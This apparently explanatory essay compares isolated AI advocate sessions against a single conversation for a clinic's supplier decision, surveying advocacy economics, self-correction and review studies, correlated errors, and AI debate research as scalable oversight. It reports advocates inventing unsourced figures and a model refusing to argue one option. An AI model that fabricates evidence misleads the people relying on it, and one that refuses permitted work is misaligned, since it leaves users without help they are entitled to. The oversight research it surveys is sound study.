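Staiman and Zhou recommend using one conversation to develop an argument, another to act as a skeptic, and a third to audit the claims against a fixed rubric and the original sources. They say the evaluator should not inherit the advocate's reasoning and preferences. Their skeptic attacks one position without having to defend another, so it is closer to a devil's advocate than to an advocate for a rival option. Their auditor would be useful in the clinic's procedure, where it could do the fact-checking in step 5.

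The most theatrical version is *Electric Monks*, named after a Douglas Adams character, a machine that believes things for its owner. It is part of a downloadable set of instructions for AI agents that Vibe Index's *dialectic* (2026) lists as added on March 2, 2026. Two agents in isolated sessions each take one side of a contradiction and must not hedge or acknowledge any merit in the other side. A third agent analyzes the disagreement and writes a synthesis, which the first two then review to check whether it incorporates their positions or merely discards them.

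The ban on hedging is useful because an advocate for staying that spends half its words praising the new supplier gives the manager little of a case to consider. For a practical decision, though, a complete ban leaves out information the manager needs, such as the risk that a pilot might split patients' records. The advocate for the pilot has just examined that option closely and can report the risk. Keeping the admission in a separate sentence at the end gets most of the benefit of both rules. *Electric Monks* also claims that isolation yields "genuinely different reasoning paths", but offers no experiment to support this. Evidence for that claim has to come from direct comparisons with a single conversation.

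### The economic case for assigned sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) is the best-known economic defense of telling someone to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, which sounds like a strange way to find out what is true. An early version of the argument appeared in *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993).

Suppose a government can favor nuclear power, favor coal, or keep its present policy. There may be one piece of evidence for nuclear power and one for coal. An investigator who looks for either piece puts in effort worth K and finds it with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one fuel, the government favors that fuel. If it turns up for both or neither, the government keeps its present policy.

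The government pays the investigator according to the decision, because a contract can easily refer to a decision but not to the quality of the evidence behind it. Let a be the bonus for a nuclear decision and b the bonus for a coal decision, both measured against the pay when nothing changes, and let a be at least as large as b. An investigator who looks only for nuclear evidence expects to gain

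xa − K.

One who looks for both expects

x(1 − x)(a + b) − 2K,

because each bonus now depends on finding one piece of evidence and failing to find the other. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the value of the second search:

x[(1 − x)b − xa] − K.

When x is one half or more, the part in square brackets can't be positive, since a is at least as large as b, so no bonuses will persuade one investigator to search in both directions. For example, let x be 0.6, K be 1 and both bonuses be 10. One search is worth 5 and two are worth 2.8. The second search takes effort and also lowers the chance of earning a bonus from 60% to 48%, because a second discovery cancels the first.

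If evidence is harder to find, large bonuses can buy both searches, but when x is 0.4, each bonus has to be 12.5K, and the government expects to pay 6K for work that costs 2K.

The government can solve the problem by hiring two advocates. It promises the nuclear advocate K/(x(1 − x)) if it chooses nuclear power and nothing otherwise, and offers the coal advocate the same terms for coal. When both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), so each expects to receive K, which just covers the effort, and the government expects to pay 2K in total. Each advocate looks only for evidence supporting its own side, so finding evidence can only help it.

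Tirole acknowledges that if the government could pay for the evidence itself, a single investigator paid K/x for each piece would do just as well. Using advocates also has a drawback, because one who happens to find evidence for the other side has no reason to hand it over. This can lead to what he calls "excessive balancing", in which present policy survives because one side hid a damaging fact and the other side found nothing.

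Later work changes some of these assumptions. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that reward the information as well as the decision, and concludes that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) considers searches that take place over time. Once the nuclear advocate has produced evidence, the coal advocate can at best restore present policy, and will stop looking unless paid for that outcome too. Having the advocates search one after the other avoids some of this extra payment, but it slows the decision or leaves less time for each search.

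### Models are instructed, not paid

Most of this does not apply to language models. A session earns no bonus if the clinic switches, and the user, not the model, pays for a longer search. The manager can ask one session for the evidence on all three options. That is close to paying for the evidence directly, and Tirole finds no advantage in having two investigators in that case. If separate advocates do better than one session asked for every side, the reason must be something other than pay, such as how text already in a conversation influences what the model writes next.

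Training might act as an incentive, as pay does. A model rewarded for final answers might have learned to stop looking once it had enough support for one of them. The economic model doesn't establish this, and the only way to find out is to compare the two arrangements on the same questions.

A smaller part of the argument still holds. A single adviser who reports that "the considerations are balanced" may have found strong evidence on both sides or none at all, and the reader can't tell which. When each option has its own advocate, the manager can easily tell the difference, because they receive either three substantial cases or three thin ones. This helps the reader whatever the advocates' motives are.

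Because a model has no fee to protect, asking it for the weakest point of its case may be enough to get it, whereas a lawyer whose fee depends on winning will resist naming it. The manager still can't be sure that the model named the real weakness instead of a harmless one, and reading the other cases is the best available check.

In the economic model, nobody argues for the present policy, and it wins whenever the evidence conflicts or is missing. In the clinic's brief, staying has its own advocate and has to win on the criteria like the other options. That seems right for the clinic, because staying would leave its staff waiting 20 seconds for every file.

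The worst mismatch is that Beniers and colleagues explicitly assume their agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence, whereas a language model can do both.

### Where advocates fail

Invented evidence is the failure most likely to mislead a judge. An advocate for staying might write that the current system has been down only twice in five years. The manager can easily catch this because the clinic's brief lists the number of outages as unknown, so any unsourced figure is made up or, at best, an unlabeled guess. The manager can strike out that sentence and leave the rest of the case alone. If an advocate has searched the web, the manager should open the source and look for the claim, since a working link proves only that the page exists.

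A case may also be weak because the model doesn't argue it properly. Signs of this are that the case uses fewer of the brief's facts than the others, consists mostly of reservations, or ends by recommending a rival option. Bad options produce weak cases too, but having a second model argue for every option helps to separate the two explanations. If both models struggle with the same option, the problem is probably the option itself.

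People who support an unpopular option can help its advocate make the case for it. In their legal cases, Suttle and Lillis also pitted a model that had seen the original lawyers' arguments against the same model without them. The informed version won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but the advantage was small, and clear only for GPT-4o, the weaker of the two advocates tested this way. So the manager could ask a receptionist who likes the current system why she likes it, and put her reasons in the brief. The manager should also ask supporters of the other options, and give every advocate all the answers.

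Sometimes an advocate refuses to argue for its option. A patient deciding whether to stop a treatment may find that one session argues for continuing, while another declines to argue for stopping and suggests talking to a doctor. That is good advice, but the refusal is not evidence about the merits of stopping, and a judge who sees one full case and one refusal will very likely count the refusal against stopping. The safety questions that Geng and colleagues chose for their debates show that models differ in what they refuse, so the patient can try another model, as long as that model writes all the cases. If every model refuses, a person has to write the missing case, or the patient should give up on the procedure for this decision.

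Even with a neutral brief, the instructions can reveal the user's preference. If the manager writes "Make the case for switching" to one advocate and "Make the case for staying anyway" to another, the word "anyway" signals that the manager expects staying to lose. A file named "reasons to switch", attached in all three sessions, also reveals the manager's preference. To catch differences in wording, the manager can replace the option's name with a blank in each message and check that the messages are then identical, including the punctuation.

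Follow-up messages are harder to keep fair. A manager may find both the case for staying and the case for switching unconvincing, yet ask only the session arguing for switching to try harder. The request seems reasonable by itself, but it gives only one option a second attempt. Any follow-up therefore has to go to every advocate in the same words, or to none.

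## Whether separate sessions improve on one conversation

The clinic's manager could get all three cases from a single conversation by asking in turn for the case for staying, for switching, and for the pilot. Separate sessions are worth the extra effort only if the earlier requests and answers in that conversation would make the later cases worse.

### What a new session leaves behind

In a single conversation, the model writes the case for switching with its case for staying already in the input. If the first case called the current system slow but dependable, the second may repeat that judgment instead of contesting it. The input also includes anything the manager types between the cases, and "Hmm, I'm not convinced" reveals a leaning as clearly as the sentence the manager took out of the brief. An advocate that sees a rival's case may also use up its 100 words answering that case. Earlier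 text can sway even a model that is supposed to judge afresh. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a model's later ones.

A new session leaves out the earlier answers, the manager's reactions and the other side's text. It still contains the brief, including any slant in it. The advocates also share the same training, so they will probably overlook many of the same things.

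Isolation also has a drawback, because separate sessions may rely on different assumptions. The sample case for switching assumed that the clinic opens 300 files a day. If the advocate for the pilot had assumed 100, the manager would have had to notice the mismatch and settle it. A model writing all the cases in one reply could use one figure throughout.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models are less likely to correct a mistake in their own reply than one in the user's message. It placed the same error in one or the other and recorded whether the model then reached the right answer. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but did not correct the same statement in its own reply.

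Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as the share of successful corrections that are lost when the error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. If such a model corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message, it would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

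Pasting a draft into a new session should help, because it makes the model's own text part of the user's message. But Tsui planted most of the errors tested. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected, even when the mistakes were shown as someone else's text.

The blind spot can also be reduced within the same session. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that almost never contain a correction. Examples written by reasoning models contain many, so current reasoning models may have less of a blind spot than the 14 models in the main test.

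### Reviewing work in a new session

The most direct comparison of new and continuing sessions is *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work in Korean, split evenly among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

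| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, again | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything. For example, a review that lists ten problems and finds two of the five planted errors has 20% precision, 40% recall and an F1 of about 27%. Song calculated F1 for each review before averaging, so the F1 in the last column differs slightly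 from what the average precision and recall would give.

The first version of the paper reported that a review in a new session beat all three alternatives. In the corrected second version, it significantly beats only a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). Its advantage over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and its advantage over a review in a new session that was also given the request falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

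Much of the change comes from one excluded run. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and dropped the run. That run had the lowest score of the condition's three, and including it would have made the new session's lead over a single same-session review significant (p = 0.043). The records for the other runs of these four conditions contain no raw model output either, so nobody can fully check them.

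Results also varied a lot between runs. The new session scored 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. It ranked highest only in the first run, and the repeated same-session review did just as well in the third.

A difference in language could have biased even the surviving result, in either direction. Reviews in a continuing session were in Korean, while many of those in new sessions were in English. Writing in English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program searched for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed errors that the English reviews identified.

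This experiment tests error-finding, so it is most relevant to checking the facts in the finished cases. If the manager wants a model to check the case for switching, it is better to use a new session than to ask the advocate that wrote it. The experiment can't show whether an advocate argues better without a rival's case in its input.

### Asking for another round

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review in a new session would find more, using the same 30 pieces of work. The paper starts from the first version's figures, including a 24.6% score for the same-session review and a significant lead for the new session (p = 0.008), which the corrected version no longer supports. That weakens the paper's premise but not its own comparisons, since all of its reviews took place in new sessions.

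A single review had an F1 of 37.6%, higher than in the earlier paper because Song had improved the scoring program. Adding a second round lowered the score to 30.3% when the new reviewer saw the first round's questions and another session's answers, 29.3% when it saw only the questions, and 26.3% when it saw neither. The version with answers found slightly more planted errors per piece (3.03 instead of 2.64) but also produced more false alarms (8.5 instead of 5.2). In pilot tests, some reviewers began criticizing the answers instead of the work.

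The 26.3% score for two independent reviews is lower than it should be because Song pooled both lists of problems and counted repeats against precision. When the second reviewer found the same real error as the first, the score fell. Without the repeats, precision would be about 24%, still clearly below the 34% for one review.

Song got the best score, 39.3%, from three independent reviews by keeping only the problems that appeared in at least two. The manager could likewise run three new sessions on a case and look first at the objections that recur. Research on AI debate addresses the separate question of whether advocates should then answer each other.

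### Reading what other sessions wrote

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, isolated the effect of reading other sessions' text. They had ten copies of a small open model answer hard questions over three rounds. In one condition, each copy read the other nine copies' reasoning before revising its answer. In another, it saw only its own previous answer. The most common answer counted as the group's answer.

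On questions in subjects such as physics and accounting, Qwen2.5-7B was right 60.7% of the time after reading the other copies' responses and 66.7% after revising alone. On difficult arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B was right 20.7% of the time after reading the other copies' responses and 48.3% after revising alone. Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant difference on either set of questions. Qwen's copies adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. On the arithmetic, Qwen did better after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading reasoning about the problem it was solving.

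These models are much weaker than the ones a manager would use, and none of them had a side to argue. Tests on newer models found smaller effects. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that models sharing the same context switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), groups of six simulated citizens either debated an issue or had each member continue alone. For five of the six models tested, the average number of citizens supporting a position at the end differed by less than 0.5 between the two conditions. The citizens changed sides in 41% to 50% of cases when debating and in 39% to 44% when alone, so most of the changes in a debate probably have little to do with the other speakers.

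Hiding the other side's text may therefore matter less with current models than the small-model results suggest. But Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed more than half its stated positions after ten rounds of determined opposition, so the effect depends on how persistently the other side argues. All these experiments also measured changes in answers, whereas an advocate's answer is fixed in advance. A rival's text might still change which arguments the advocate makes.

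### The same frame in every session

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, the voting study with 82 models, shows that isolation does little to counter a slanted question. In its scenario, every living person must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive regardless, but those who choose B survive only if enough other people choose it too. In one wording, the model will survive if it chooses A, and will die if it chooses B and fewer than half of people do the same. In the other, everyone will survive if more than half choose B.

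The researchers used a new session for every answer, with no memory or system prompt. The share choosing B, the cooperative option, still rose from 4.3% under the wording about individual survival to 68.8% under the wording about everyone. It rose in all 11 model families, from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

Only the second wording states that everyone can survive. A reader of the first has to infer this, so part of the effect may come from stating a consequence rather than implying it. A brief can easily have the same fault, for example by spelling out what happens if a migration goes well but not if it goes badly. The researchers also suggest that isolation strengthens framing effects, but the study can't show this because they did not test models that could communicate.

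### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Even a perfect brief leaves the advocates with similar blind spots. Suppose the choice depends on one fact, such as the risk that a pilot splits patients' records between two systems, and each session has a 30% chance of missing it. If two sessions miss it independently, both do so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the probability that both miss it is

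p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each session's chance of missing the fact and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 0.3 and ρ at 0.6, this is 0.09 + 0.126, or 21.6%.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both sessions miss the fact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% |
| 0.9 | 27.9% |
| 1 | 30% |

A second, independent session would cut the risk by 21 points, from 30% to 9%. With a correlation of 0.6 between the sessions, it cuts the risk by 8.4 points, so 60% of the benefit is lost. In general, the share of the benefit lost equals the correlation.

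Measured correlations can be high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. These figures describe wrong answers, not facts missing from an argument, so they are only a rough guide to correlations between advocates.

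Correlated errors also limit what a vote can achieve. N voters whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges, equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

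Advocates have an advantage here because they do not vote. A manager who recognizes the importance of the decisive fact can act on it even if only one of three cases mentions it.

### Changing the model instead of the session

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much reviewers' findings overlap, using the same 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. Both missed 65, compared with about 54 expected from their individual scores if their misses were independent.

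The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so part of its advantage may be that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The study also reuses the earlier records for Claude, so the same doubts about their source and scoring apply. Still, it gives some support to having two models each write all three cases when a decision justifies six sessions.

Changing only the session seems to do little about blind spots. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the errors both found, divided by the errors either found. Two Claude reviews in new sessions overlapped by 52.2%, while a new-session review and a same-session review overlapped by 59.9%. If a new session had changed what Claude noticed, the second figure should have been clearly lower.

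### Sessions with unequal context

Sessions may differ more if they are given different information, as *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends. Ploidy, a research prototype, gives one session a project's full background and another only the question and any code to be reviewed. Ploidy's *Session Orchestration* (2026) describes running them in two separate terminals, or having a server build each session's input from scratch. The sessions are isolated only while they form their opening positions. They then read and challenge each other's positions, and the program combines the results.

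Ploidy's *Research* page compares this with the same number of sessions that all have the full background, on three long tasks about software decisions. The scores are F1 for finding known problems, with two sessions of each kind:

| Model | Unequal context | Full context for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.8% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 50.0% |

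Ploidy concludes that more capable models benefit more from unequal context. The data are too limited to show this, because each condition ran only once and the model being tested also graded the results. The page also relies on the first version of Song's figures for its claim that separating sessions helps.

Giving the clinic's advocates unequal context would be unfair, since an option could lose just because its advocate had less information. Unequal context may be more useful before the advocates start, when the manager could show the brief to a session with no background and ask what a stranger to the clinic would need to know.

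### No direct test of the whole procedure

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to compare isolated advocates with one session listing the arguments for every option. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of this comparison. Song's reviewers looked for errors, Bertalanič and Fortuna's models had no assigned sides, and Ploidy's sessions had unequal information. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) assigns one model to praise an essay and another to criticize it, but the critic reads the praise first.

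Isolated-session advocacy assigns each option an advocate and separates the advocates, but the assignment alone may produce much of the benefit. An advocate for staying could use the current system's outage log, which an advocate for switching might ignore, so opposed assignments could make the sessions less likely to overlook the same evidence. But a single session can also argue for each option in turn. If it did as well with the same brief, word limits and judge, separate sessions would be unnecessary.

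Until someone runs that trial, the main reasons to use separate sessions are that they take little extra effort and are certain to exclude some influences. For a small decision, the manager could reasonably use one session, give it the neutral brief, and ask for all three cases in a single reply. The model would still have the earlier cases in its context when it wrote the later ones, but the manager could not react between them.

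## AI debate as oversight, and whether rebuttals help

Isolated advocates never answer each other. In the clinic example, the advocate for switching assumed 300 files a day. The advocate for staying had good reason to challenge that figure but never saw it. A second round, in which each advocate reads the other cases and replies, could expose weak points like this one, but it would also end the isolation and double the manager's reading.

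Most of the evidence on this choice comes from research on debate, a procedure in which AI systems argue before a judge for competing answers, or for and against a single answer, usually with rebuttals. Its inventors wanted a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The experiments therefore measure how often the judge reaches the right answer, and provide little evidence on whether the judge's answer depends on the wording of the question.

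### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game while at OpenAI. Its simplest version has five rules:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents alternate short statements up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
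5. One agent's win is the other's loss.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the two answers would choose Bali without knowing about the passport. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would reject Bali because of a problem that can be solved. So a single rebuttal can inform or mislead a judge, depending on whether the other side has a reply.

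The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth convincingly, because its opponent would expose a falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. It could fail wherever refuting a falsehood takes much longer than stating it.

The judge also needs evidence to check the advocates' claims against. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, the clinic's brief leaves out how often the current system goes down. Two advocates could argue about its reliability for ten rounds without getting closer to that number, which the manager could find in a log.

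The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Pixels are unusually good evidence for a debate because agents can choose misleading ones but can't make them up.

### What replies add in theory

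A long calculation illustrates the theoretical case for rebuttals. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a million, and Bob disputes her count. The judge can test whether any single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice must also state how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half the same way, and Bob names the part he disputes. After about 20 splits they disagree about one number, which the judge tests.

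Irving and colleagues put this in general terms. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question q. If only Alice speaks, she wins when some case x passes the check H(q, x). If Bob may answer her with y, she wins when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that there is a case x that passes the check whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the same judge settle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to quick checks can settle every problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play by both agents, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not a prediction about people.

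In the formula, Bob chooses y after seeing x. An isolated advocate writes y without seeing x, so it can attack the rival option but not the particular argument made for it. Isolated advocacy therefore resembles a debate that stops after the opening statements, and it gives up the advantage the theory is built on. Experiments can test whether real judges get that advantage from real rebuttals.

### Early experiments and hidden texts

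The first tests of debate on long texts found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right or a wrong answer to a question about them. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations and arguments for both answers, some only the quotations, and some neither.

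Judges did best with the quotations alone and worst with neither quotations nor arguments. Each writer argued for one answer without responding to the other argument, so the setup is close to isolated advocacy with human advocates. The result suggests that the evidence the advocates picked out was useful and that the arguments they built on it added nothing. The time limit may have contributed to this result, although pilot tests with limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave similar results.

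Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither addressed the other's faults. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by having writers add a reply to each argument. The judges, selected for their performance in a pilot, now had up to five minutes for each decision. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading the arguments and replies, compared with 74.8% when they had only the story and the quotations. When the payment rules encouraged them to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study found no evidence that the arguments helped, even with replies.

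Debate worked better when the judge could see less of the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges with limited access to a text could tell which answer was true by following a debate in which the debaters quoted the text and the judges could take part.

Two larger studies followed in 2024, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares them in its literature review. Both measured debate against consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*) found gains from debate when the judge could not see the source text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and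 found smaller gains where the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from showing judges quotations from a text they couldn't see. The clinic's manager has the same one-page brief as the advocates, so the weaker results are more relevant here. If the advocates search the web, the manager is more like the judges who couldn't see the text, and competing advocates can help more.

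### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues ran the most informative test of debate without hidden evidence, and it includes a direct test of rebuttals. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem. The same model, acting as critic, saw the solution and stated whether it agreed. The proposer and critic then wrote two rounds of speeches, working simultaneously so that neither saw the other's speech from the same round. A weaker model read everything and judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition there was no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution.

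The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The gains below are in points out of 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
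| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and the changes in the last two are not, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of 3 to 5 points there. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while the rate at which they rejected right solutions hardly changed.

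Some of the first gain came from the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues replaced them with a simpler version, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 while the debate score rose only from 83.3 to 84.7. This is only weak evidence that a judge who hears two sides depends less on how its instructions are worded, because the simpler version left out several instructions instead of rephrasing them, and the comparison was of overall scores, not of how many verdicts flipped.

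Two conditions separated the pairings that gained from those that did not. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of summarizing it. In the three pairings that gained, transcript reviews found that the judges had checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. With gpt-oss, checking fell from 82% under consultancy, where the judge had no critic, to 31% under debate.

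These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Another result supports the first condition. When the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge of the same size as the debaters, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge could already find most of the errors the critic pointed out.

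### What removing the rebuttals tested

To test whether the rebuttals helped, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening. In these tasks, the opening accounted for all the measurable benefit of debate. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems. In the first pairing, the score was slightly higher without the later speeches (84.6 against 83.3).

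That result supports stopping early, but it doesn't show that advocates need no replies. The critic read the solution before writing its opening, so the opening was already a reply. An advocate for staying, by contrast, has not read the case for switching.

The critic also chose its own stance. When a critic that is usually right says that a solution is wrong, its disagreement is evidence, and a judge can do well by adopting its verdict. In the pairings that gained, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's own. An advocate assigned to argue for staying would do so in any case, so the manager can learn only from its reasons, not from the fact that it disagrees with the other advocates.

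A preliminary experiment on the two Qwen pairings comes closer to isolated advocacy. A second consultant solved the same problem and defended its own solution without seeing the first consultant's work. Adding this consultant raised the score by 2.1 points in the pairing with the larger judge, which could easily be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points in the other, which was statistically significant. Neither consultant had an assigned side, so both might have defended the same answer. The judge also ruled on each solution separately instead of choosing between them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a second independent case will help.

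The two experiments with independently written cases, by Parrish and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, found no reliable gain in accuracy. Results from experiments on full debates therefore can't be used as evidence that isolated cases improve decisions. The lack of a reliable gain is not evidence against using isolation to keep one case from influencing another.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied debates with assigned sides, which resemble the clinic's procedure more closely. They analyzed the judgments of 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as quantum computers and black hole imaging. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. One question was whether the United States in the 1970s banned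 supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and gave up.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

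Another 80 people had a consultancy session, in which a single copy of Claude argued for an assigned statement and answered their questions. Their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These tests compare each group with its own starting point. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and the groups started ten points apart. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Final accuracy was 53 of 92 after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, and a rough calculation from the published counts suggests this gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24). The same calculation gives p ≈ 0.03 for the difference between the two groups' changes, which is harder to attribute to chance, but that figure is not corrected for the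 study's many other comparisons.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the 16-point gain in the main condition.

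Models benefited less from the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% correct to 79% after a debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. For this judge, the researchers did compare the two procedures directly and found no significant difference. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, largely because it favored whichever argument came first. The stronger models could probably already answer many of the questions, so a debate had little to add.

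The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% of the time with the false one, a slightly wider gap than before it read them. The instruction to answer from the assigned perspective was a much stronger push than a user's "I'm leaning toward the new supplier." Still, hearing both sides did not correct a slant in the judge's own prompt. A model that judges the clinic's cases should get the neutral brief, as the advocates do.

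### Contested claims and earlier beliefs

People bring their own beliefs to a debate without being told to. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o, given sources to cite, argued over three rounds, and participants could question it. The study compared debate directly with consultancy, using 448 sessions of each.

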